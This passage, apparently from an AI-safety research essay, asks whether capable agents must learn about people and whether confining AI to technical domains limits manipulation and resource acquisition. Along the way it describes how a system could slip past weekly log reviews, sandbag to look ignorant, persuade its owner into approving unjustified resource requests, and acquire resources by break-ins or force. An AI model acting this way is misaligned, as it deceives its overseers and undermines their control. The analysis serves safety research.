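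A system that knows little about people can also underestimate the value of learning about them. If it has never had an order refused and assumes that approval is certain, it calculates that finding out whether the staff will approve an order has no value, even if they actually refuse half of all large orders.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

Value of information concerns what an agent has reason to learn, while several theorems address what an agent must already have learned if it performs well. The oldest is the "good regulator" theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. It is usually summarized as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. If this were true in the ordinary sense of "model", nothing could manage a supply chain well without a model of the suppliers.

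The proof shows much less. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. The theorem counts this fixed set of responses as a model, even if the response is the same in every state. In a cave where the temperature never changes, a heater that is always off would count as a model of the cave.

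*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it keeps performing well when that environment changes in a wide enough range of ways. A causal model covers what would happen if someone intervened. For example, it would include that rain leads people to carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. The closer the agent's performance is to the best possible, the more accurate its model has to be.

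The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified example, an agent can sell stored electricity now for $50, or wait. Waiting earns $100 if the price jumps tonight and nothing if it doesn't, because the battery leaks. The price always jumps if a certain power station shuts down. A researcher tells the agent that someone will shut the station with probability q, and raises q from zero until the agent switches from selling to waiting. At that point the two options must be worth the same:

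100 × (q + (1 − q)p) = 50

where p is the chance of a jump while the station is running. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p is 0.2. The researcher has learned something about the electricity market without looking inside the agent.

This result covers only the parts of the world that affect the agent's payoff. It also assumes that the agent's decisions don't change its environment, which excludes any buyer large enough to move a price. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites a 2025 extension by Ceriscioli and Mohan to sequences of decisions that change the environment.

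Richens and colleagues studied agents that pursue many goals in an environment that doesn't change. Researchers use "world model" for several things, including video generators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Here it means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. A goal can have up to n steps that the agent must complete in order, and n is its depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine each probability P with an error of at most

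√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method again relies on choices. Suppose a provider refuses some unknown share of orders. The researcher asks the agent to choose between two goals for its next 20 orders, one achieved if at most k fail and the other if more than k fail. If the agent prefers "more than k" for every k up to 5 and "at most k" from 6 upwards, it is acting as if about 6 in 20 orders, or 30%, fail.

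The table gives the largest possible error for an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one.

| Depth of goals | Event that happens half the time | Event that happens 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 percentage points | 4.7 percentage points |
| 101 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,001 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

At a depth of 101, the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still meet the standard. This matters for resource acquisition because a small buyer may rarely face an audit or a police investigation, but a single one could end the whole enterprise.

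The depth of the goals matters more than the success rate. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of depth 1,001 must still know the probability of a 50% likely event to within about 7 percentage points. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes doesn't happen, but the models recovered from their choices were still fairly accurate on average.

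Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal concerns only the immediate result of the next action, even a perfect agent's choices show at most which of two actions is more likely to work, not how likely each is to work. So a system that only ever minimises the cost of its next purchase doesn't need a model of the world, however well it does this.

### An environment with people in it

Applying these theorems to a market requires describing the market as a set of states. If those states include "the lender has refused" and "the county has opened an inquiry", an agent that does well at a wide range of long goals must have learned how likely its actions are to bring them about. This is level 4 knowledge, because it lets the agent predict people's responses.

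Whether the agent also needs level 5 depends on how its goals are phrased. A lender's response depends on beliefs that the agent cannot see, but Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops that assumption and also allows agents to choose partly at random. Richens and colleagues' result still holds for goals about the hidden states themselves, such as making the lender trust the buyer. But if the goals concern only what the agent observes, such as a number in an account, it may achieve them without knowing the world behind the observations. Cifuentes leaves open which parts of the world such an agent would have to know.

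Markets with people in them also break some of the theorems' assumptions:

- The probabilities must stay the same over time, but a supplier who has been cheated once reacts differently next time. *MetaMind* (2026), a paper on predicting other agents, adds that the same observed change can fit several explanations of who caused it.
- The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, but a system that its owner has deleted cannot get back to buying processors.
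- The agent must do well across a broad set of goals, while buying things at posted prices is a narrow one.

The theorems therefore support a weaker version of the incapacity claim. A system with no information about how people respond can't be good at every long goal in a world where those responses matter. It could still be good at some, possibly including gaining control of a lot of resources. The theorems also don't show that a system would learn about people, since one that doesn't learn might fail at some goals.

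They also leave open what form the knowledge takes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the causal theorem doesn't establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. It also raises the possibility that an agent could use concepts that can't be expressed in human ones. Such an agent might predict a bank's decisions accurately without having any concept that corresponds to a banker.

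### A price with a seven-day cycle

Hourly electricity prices vary with the sun and the seasons, but they also follow a seven-day cycle, which has no astronomical cause. It exists because most people work on weekdays and rest at the weekend. Suppose power costs $50 a megawatt-hour on weekdays and $30 on Sundays, and a system needs 100 megawatt-hours a week. By averaging past prices for each of the week's 168 hours, the system can find the cheap hours and save $2,000 a week by using its power then. This is level 2, because the system treats Sunday only as the cheap part of a repeating pattern.

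Public holidays are harder to learn from prices. Some Mondays are priced like Sundays, and Easter moves from year to year. A system that sees only prices might need decades of data to work out when Easter falls, but one with a calendar could look it up.

The price record also doesn't show whether power is cheap on Sundays because factories are quiet, or whether cheap power somehow makes factories close. Richens and Everitt stress that observations alone usually can't settle the direction of cause and effect. A small buyer can ignore the question, but a buyer large enough to raise the Sunday price has to know whether factories would react.

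Suppose the price then triples to $150. In the system's records, heat waves that lasted three days caused nine out of ten such jumps. This time the cause is a strike at several power stations, and suppose strikes last thirty days. Buying a week's power now would cost an extra $10,000, while each day of delay costs the project $1,000.

- If the system waits until the price falls, it expects to lose 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 30,000 = $5,700.
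- If it could tell a strike from a heat wave, it would wait through heat waves and buy at once during strikes, and lose 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 10,000 = $3,700.
- If it can't tell them apart but gives up waiting after three days, it loses 0.9 × 3,000 + 0.1 × 13,000 = $4,000.

Knowing about strikes is therefore worth $2,000 to a system that waits however long it takes, but only $300 to one with a simple rule for when to give up. A system without a concept of a strike can do surprisingly well if it can react afterwards.

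A new law may leave no time to react. A buyer could not have predicted from past prices that Texas would stop connecting new data centres in August 2026, and a buyer that noticed only when the grid operator refused its connection had already lost its place. A system at level 3 can read such an order once officials publish it, but predicting the order takes level 5. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. A system could therefore handle every purchase well for years and still be unprepared for a new law.

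A system can also learn things from a strike or a new law that it doesn't learn from ordinary days, because such an event is in effect an experiment that the system could not have run itself. If a strike keeps the price of power high every day for a month and the factories still close on Sundays, then cheap power probably isn't what closes them. Richens and Everitt note that data from a changed environment can in principle reveal causes that the original data leave ambiguous.

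### Inferring what no document states

Developers could try to keep a system ignorant of people by removing information about them from its training data, but technical material would still contain clues. For example, chemical safety sheets include warnings to keep a product out of the reach of children. A system might infer from this that there are small creatures that may swallow harmful things.

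Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can combine such clues. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a known city and one of five cities identified only by codes such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city, so no single statement identified it. When asked which real city a code stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick the city's local food from a list.

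The model did this without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements into a prompt, the model essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the locations during training. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability may improve with scale. But performance varied a lot between tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time, which are now several generations old, were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake.

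In other experiments, models learned more than their training data stated. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to choose risky options and could report, when asked, that they were risk-takers. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), one model that had learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave as if it lived in the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers models that use facts from earlier training to explain later examples.

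All these models had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which probably explains much of the result. A system trained only on geometry could locate City 50337 from its distances to three known cities, by drawing a circle around each and finding the one point where the circles cross. But it couldn't infer that the city is called Paris, or what people eat there, because neither follows from the distances. Similarly, a system without human text could probably infer that something in the world follows a seven-day rhythm, but would have much more trouble inferring weekends, trade unions or bank managers. Testing models trained with and without human text on the same scattered clues would settle this, but nobody seems to have done it.

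### How little data is enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *That Alien Message* is a well-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data. In its story, people discover that beings outside their universe are sending them images. The people think so much faster than the beings that they have years to study each image. They work out the physics of the outside world and eventually trick the beings into helping them escape. Yudkowsky also suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

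The opposing view is that data and experiments limit learning, however clever the learner is. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can't reliably pursue long goals in a domain that it can't model in advance. It would then have to learn through interaction, and could do so only as fast as the interaction allows.

The two views conflict less if we separate laws of nature from facts about people. The law of gravity is short and holds everywhere, so a few frames can rule out most alternatives. Facts about people are often arbitrary. Physics can't reveal which side of the road a country drives on or which documents a county accepts. In the café game, a player needed three bits to choose among eight cafés, and a superintelligence would need the same three bits.

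Intelligence can still reduce the number of questions. Suppose an office accepts only one of 1,000 possible forms of application. Trying them one at a time takes about 500 attempts on average. If the system can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining possibilities, ten tests are enough.

This works less well when the answers vary from case to case. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that it takes at least 122 tosses to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The system would need as many applications to tell whether lenders accept a given kind of application 70% or 80% of the time. If each answer takes a week and the system sends ten applications at a time, it needs at least 13 weeks. Thinking faster would not shorten this, but sending all 122 at once would cut it to one week.

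But a system may not have to experiment, because people have already written down most of what it needs. How much and how fast it can learn then depends mainly on its connections to the world. The levels in this table are rough judgements, because no experiment has measured them.

| What the system can reach | What it could learn about people | Highest level it could plausibly reach |
|---|---|---|
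| A closed physics simulator | Traces of the simulator's designers | 1 |
| A feed of prices | Weekly cycles, holidays, the effects of shocks | 2 |
| Technical papers and code | Payment routines, licences, safety rules | 3 |
| Ordering and payment tools | Which requests succeed | A crude 4 |
| The open web | Nearly everything people have written | 5 |

A system with web access could also skip most of the learning by downloading a language model. Several companies release theirs for anyone to use, and a large one may take up 500 gigabytes, which takes a little over an hour to download at one gigabit a second. The system would still have to find computers to run the model and learn to ask it useful questions, but this is much easier than learning about people from scratch. The availability of these models is probably the strongest reason to expect the learning to be fast.

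### Would overseers notice?

Developers choose a system's training data, so they can know what it read, but they cannot see what it inferred. Treutlein and colleagues point out that inferred knowledge is hard to monitor because it is never written down, and that a model can use it without stating it. Asking the system sometimes works, as it did with the unknown cities and the risk-takers, but overseers have to think of the right question, and a system that learned only from simulations may not be able to answer in words.

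Overseers could instead use the method behind the world-model theorems, offering the system choices between goals that depend on how often people refuse its orders and checking whether its choices match the real refusal rates. This requires no access to the system's internals. But the causal version of the method assumes unlimited exact queries, as *Math for AI safety* notes, and Richens and colleagues warn that their version may underestimate what an agent knows, for example if the agent plans badly. A system that deliberately chose badly would also look ignorant.

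*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* argues that agents that see only their own history must hold in memory whatever they know about their particular environment. Overseers could therefore also check what a deployed system has learned about people by comparing its memory from one week to the next, though they would still have to interpret what had changed.

Learning by experiment is easier to detect because it involves other people. If a physics system sent 122 loan applications, every lender would have a record, and at least one might call the system's owner. But a few failed orders look the same whether the system is probing its suppliers or making mistakes. Reading prices leaves no distinctive trace if the system needs them for its work anyway.

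A download would show up clearly in the network logs, but someone would have to read them in time. If the owner checks the logs every Monday, a system that finishes its download on a Tuesday morning has six days to use what it learned before the next check.

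## What follows for restricting a system to technical domains

Network logs can show that a system is learning about people only after it has begun. Two proposals are meant to prevent such learning by confining a system to subjects like physics and engineering. Both mainly address manipulation and leave open what resources a confined system could buy or take.

### Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie

In writing on AI safety, a "genie" is a system that carries out orders of limited scope, unlike one that pursues long-term goals on its own. In *Behaviorist genie*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a genie that avoids modeling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. It could still understand matter and machines extremely well, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might be able to invent nanotechnology.

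Yudkowsky wanted to keep the system from manipulating its programmers and from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. He thought restricting a genie to technical domains might make it significantly easier to build safely, but he expected most of the other problems of controlling it to remain.

Yudkowsky sketched two designs. In the first, the system detects when a problem is becoming a problem about minds and switches to one of the approved models. This works only if it can reliably tell every time it is trying to model a person or, he added, anything else that people partly affect. In the second, developers build a system that doesn't improve itself and whose algorithms they know, and people approve each new subject before the system may model it. He warned that the system might try to model a new subject involving people every second. At a minute per request,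 checking all 86,400 daily requests would take 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Hubinger's STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a simpler plan. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools (methods for working out what a neural network is computing) to check that the model's computations concern only those problems.

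Hubinger thought that the best possible STEM AI would probably have convergent aims, such as acquiring resources, that put it at odds with people, so he didn't expect the training itself to produce a harmless model. The plan therefore depends on the model never considering the world outside its problems.

He warned that even that isn't quite enough, because a model that considers only its own subject could create other models that consider more. Suppose a STEM AI has to reduce the cost of cooling a data centre. It trains a small forecasting program on records of the building's load, and the program learns that the load falls on Sundays and public holidays and rises after advertising campaigns. An inspector who examines the STEM AI finds only engineering, because the information about people is in the forecasting program.

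Hubinger saw two possible remedies. Developers could try to prevent the model from containing or creating anything that searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such searches but make sure that each one scores its output against a fixed standard, regardless of the consequences. A system of the second kind would have little reason to acquire resources, because buying processors today brings benefits only later. This remedy might therefore do more to limit resource acquisition than restricting the system to technical subjects.

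### Prices and kettles

A buyer has to model prices, and people affect every price. On a strict reading of Yudkowsky's condition, a system that compares two listings for processor time is already modelling people, so no system that buys things could meet the condition without some approved models. A table of past prices looks like a good candidate for approval because it can't suffer and would be of little use for deceiving anyone.

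Deciding how much an approved model may cover is harder. Suppose developers let the system's price forecasts depend on the date and the hour but not on its own orders. The system can still find the cheap hours for electricity, as any small buyer can at level 2. But if it tries to buy a fifth of a year's supply of large transformers, each extra one may add 1.4 times its price to the bill, as in the earlier example. The system would expect each to add only its price, so it would order too many. The rule makes large purchases wasteful without preventing them, so developers would also have to limit what the system can spend.

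It is easy to see that people affect prices, but less easy to see that they affect the frequency of mains electricity. Mains electricity alternates at close to 50 or 60 cycles a second, depending on the country, and the rate dips slightly when millions of people switch on their kettles at half-time of a televised match. A physics system that removes mains interference from a delicate measurement is therefore modelling something people affect. A detector strict enough to block that system would also block much of experimental physics.

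A looser detector needs a threshold. The size of people's influence is a poor basis for one, because the mains frequency and the price of electricity carry some of the same information about demand. What the system could do with its model would be a better test, but that is much harder to check automatically. So a system that buys things can't meet Yudkowsky's condition literally, but it can meet a relaxed version in which people decide which models are harmless.

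### What a restriction would block

The incapacity claim is too strong as a general statement. A system at level 3 can buy from a price list, and cyanobacteria spread over the planet at level 0. The claim is closest to true for industrial purchases that lenders, chip suppliers and neighbours have to agree to, but even there a system may be able to hire help.

The table covers the case where the restriction keeps a system at level 3 or below, so that it can use prices and written procedures but can't predict how people will respond.

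| Route | Knowledge needed, small scale | Knowledge needed, large scale | What restriction blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying at posted prices | 2–3 | 4, once orders move the price | Planning around sellers' reactions | Small orders through an owner's account |
| Trading on price patterns | 2 | 4 | Allowing for its own effect on other traders | Modest profits until others find the same patterns |
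| Industrial purchases | 3, for a single application | 5, for loans, chips and local opposition | Negotiation and persuasion | Applying in many places, or paying far above the usual price |
| Hiring people or a language model | 3–4 | 4, and 5 for those with real discretion | Judging who is honest | Generous pay for results it can measure |
| Breaking into computers | 0–1, using only software faults | 3–5, to keep access once owners respond | Tricking owners and anticipating their response | Finding and using software faults |
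| Taking by force | 1, with an overwhelming advantage | 5, to win allies or run what it takes | Alliances and running an occupied economy | Designing weapons |
| Self-copying industry | 0, on empty land with all parts supplied | 3–5 on Earth, for land and missing parts | Deals with owners and officials | Designing the machines and making more of the parts |
| Investment by people | 0 | 0 | Nothing | Growth for as long as people want the output |

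Restricting a system to technical domains works best against ways of acquiring resources that need someone's agreement. It does much less against break-ins, weapons and self-copying machines, because these depend mostly on the technical knowledge that developers are trying to give the system. A system with resource-seeking goals could still take resources in these ways even if it could no longer bargain for them.

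Restricting a system to technical domains protects more while the system is too small to force anyone to do anything, because the restriction makes it harder to buy what it needs to grow. Once the system has a large technical advantage, the restriction gives much less protection. Shah also doubts that it would protect against systems far smarter than people, but for a different reason, which is that they could learn rapidly.

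Developers could also leave out some technical subjects, such as computer security and the physics of weapons. One experiment shows how well this can work for a single subject.

### Keeping knowledge out

The learning-first claim is right that most large acquisitions require a system to learn about people, but how long this takes depends heavily on what the system can access. A system with web access could download a language model in about an hour, so restricting only its training data may not delay it for long.

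In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how durable a restriction on training data can be by trying to build language models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They listed key terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the stronger version of their filter, they deleted all flagged documents, which removed about 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the specialised material for the final phase. In the weaker version, a small program trained on labelled examples reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Running this program took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

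They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the hazardous biology when shown the possible answers one at a time. They showed no loss of general knowledge or common sense.

The more unusual result was that the filtered models still substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text quickly undid one of the best of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

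The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, or 34 processor-hours. The system that bought a thousand processor-hours could run it 29 times, so the experiment gives little evidence of how long a filter would withstand attacks from a buyer with that much computing time. The buyer would also need suitable text, which is easier to find for human behaviour than for hazardous biology.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on 1,000 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and they did well. This makes filtering less effective as a restriction on a system that has to buy things, because the system can learn about people from a supplier's email, a contract or a rejection letter at the moment it needs to.

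Circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model so that hazardous topics scramble its internal activity, did help here. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the passage. But no combination of safeguards resisted an attack that first trained the model on the subject and then gave it the passage.

Filtering out knowledge of people would be much harder than filtering out hazardous biology. Hazardous biology is a narrow subject with its own vocabulary, and the filter still removed about one document in twelve. A similar list for human behaviour would have to include words like "customer", "promise" and "want", and would flag most of what people write. Results on tests of general ability would also change. In two of the tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, a model has to finish a passage or predict what happens next in an everyday situation, so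 a model that knew nothing about people should fail them.

A filter that catches nearly all the documents on a subject could still leave many in the training data. Suppose the data contains 500 million documents, 1% of which describe how businesses treat their customers, and a filter catches 99% of those. The 50,000 that remain are twice the number of statements from which Treutlein and colleagues' model worked out the identities of five cities. That model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing, though, so a filtered model would have less background knowledge to combine with the clues in the remaining documents.

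Developers may also find it hard to tell whether a filter has worked. On the original multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove the questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. A test of knowledge about people would probably contain similar shortcuts, since people write the questions.

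They also did the opposite of filtering and trained the models on false information about the hazardous subject. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them which concepts belonged together. Developers who tried to mislead a system about people might face the same problem.

### Telling physics from people

The inspection claim requires only that overseers can tell when a system stops being ignorant of human society. By 2021, Scott Garrabrant considered this the strongest reason to avoid human models, although the argument does not appear in *Thoughts on Human Models*. He thought that after perhaps twenty years of serious work, inspectors might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them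 or to help them honestly. It is therefore better to forbid thinking about people altogether.

Suppose an inspection tool scores a system's activity by how much it resembles manipulation. Physics scores 0 on average, honest thinking about people scores 4, and manipulation scores 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff of 2 between physics and honest thinking about people misclassifies about 2% of each. A cutoff of 4.5 between honest thinking about people and manipulation misclassifies 31% of each.

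These invented scores also illustrate what happens when the system starts buying things. If work on prices, terms of service and order forms scores 2 on average, the cutoff between permitted activity and thinking about people moves to 3, and the error rate rises to 16%. A system that only solves problems and never has to acquire anything is the easiest to inspect.

Shah agreed with the direction of the argument but had several doubts. He was more optimistic than Garrabrant about detecting manipulation directly, for example by examining the concepts a network has learned and checking what it would have done in other situations. He also saw a drawback to keeping out information about people by judging only a system's results and not its reasoning steps. The system would then have to find its own way of reasoning, perhaps through something like artificial evolution.

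Reasoning that developed in this way might be alien and hard to read. In the example, the standard deviation could then be 2 for every kind of activity. The inspector would misjudge 16% even when separating pure physics from thinking about people, so the restriction would lose much of its advantage. Garrabrant accepted that this was a real danger, but argued that the two risks are different in kind and that researchers should study both because neither approach looks safe enough.

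Garrabrant had another worry that the six-level scale doesn't capture. A system might need to reason about agents in general, meaning anything that pursues goals, to do powerful technical work. It could then infer that some agent was running it and look for weaknesses in that agent's defences, without knowing that the agent was human. Garrabrant would forbid such reasoning too, but he wasn't sure that a very capable system could do without it.

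*Thoughts on Human Models* makes a related argument about checking a system's proposals. It compares two systems that design a transit network. If the system knows nothing about people, an attractive design is good evidence of a sound one, because the system could not have aimed at attractiveness. If the system has a model of what people approve of, the design may be attractive partly because of that model. The same problem arises when students learn from past exam papers, because high marks then show less about how well they know the subject.

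The argument also applies to a system that asks its owner for more processors. Suppose half of its requests are justified, and the owner approves 90% of the justified ones and 10% of the others. Then 90% of the approved requests are justified. If the system learns what convinces the owner and gets 80% of its unjustified requests approved, that share falls to about 53%. The owner is often a system's easiest source of resources, and a system that knows little about people is less able to exploit the owner.

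Owners can unintentionally weaken this protection if they adjust the system every time they catch a bad request, because they gradually select a system whose bad requests look good. Kumar and Garrabrant expected this effect to be weaker than deliberate optimisation by the system, since it operates only when someone makes a change.

### The cost in usefulness

Yudkowsky called his restriction very severe, and it rules out much of what people want from AI. In a 2019 comment on Kumar and Garrabrant's post, Shah argued that this loss is nearly unavoidable, because people want very specific behaviour from an AI system and have to tell it what they want. Picking out one design from a million takes 20 yes-or-no answers, and a hospital involves thousands of such choices. A system that understands all these answers already has a model of people, perhaps an implicit one. Shah wrote in the Alignment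 Newsletter that a system without human models won't be very useful, and people will use other techniques.

An engineering system could have a detailed list of a hospital's requirements, including door widths and the number of beds, and still be no better at persuading a banker to approve a loan.

Shah's other objection is harder to answer. He thought that work on avoiding human models would matter mainly if one developer gained a long lead and used AI to prevent others from building something dangerous. But a system without human models couldn't consider how society would respond to its plans, so people would have to devise the plans and the system could contribute only a particular technology. Participants in a 2021 discussion disagreed about how much that would achieve. One thought that someone who had invented nuclear weapons in 1800 would have gained a great strategic advantage. Shah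 thought the inventor would struggle to turn that advantage into control unless they were already a major power, and another participant couldn't see how anyone could do it without enormous destruction.

Comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* debate whether a system can follow instructions without predicting people. A commenter called Paul, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, doubted that a system could follow an order like "do no harm" without predicting what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky thought it could be a lot easier to have a cautious system make a burrito than to have it predict what people would think of burritos made by AI. The system could try to change as little as possible, list the large effects it expected and let people check them.

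For a large purchase, the system could report that its order would use a fifth of the year's transformers, and a person could then work out how manufacturers and rivals would react. Paul replied that asking people about every medium-term decision would soon become impractical. That would be a serious problem for a system that makes thousands of purchases a day, but a much smaller one for a system that orders a data centre every two years.

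Hubinger was more hopeful about the economic value of a restricted system, since solving purely technical problems such as protein folding could bring large benefits, including cures for major illnesses. But unlike the ten other approaches he compared, STEM AI can't help researchers make later systems safe, because its own safety comes from never thinking about people. It might even make the situation worse if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build. He suggested focusing it on technology that might help with safety, such as detailed computer simulations of a human brain, though he wasn't sure this would work.

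A comment under Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* dismisses the idea as too improbable to be worth much thought for now. The commenter found it hard to believe that people would give up so much effectiveness for safety unless the world was very well coordinated and every reasonable alternative had failed. That is a strong objection to a restricted general assistant, but developers already choose narrow systems, such as AlphaFold, when these do the job well. Shah also cited AlphaFold, but he would bet against training a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, because learning from them is so much easier.

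The comment's second objection is that if a system becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something must be deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause harm some other way. Readers who discussed Kumar and Garrabrant's post offered a partial reply. They argued that safety is a matter of degree, and that a method that works for a system with some abilities may fail for one with more. The first developers of very capable systems will probably be short of time and experience, so it makes sense to give them an easier problem. The readers conceded that nobody yet knew how to define a permitted subject precisely enough for a machine to keep to it.

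The kind of harm a fault can do also depends on the system's knowledge. In 2019, OpenAI reported an accident with its language model GPT-2, which it was training to write text that human raters would like. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and a second reversal kept the text fluent. Because the raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, the model learned to produce only that. With the same error, a system with knowledge only of chemistry could have ruined a batch of chemicals or blown up a reactor, but it would have had no record of what people found offensive.
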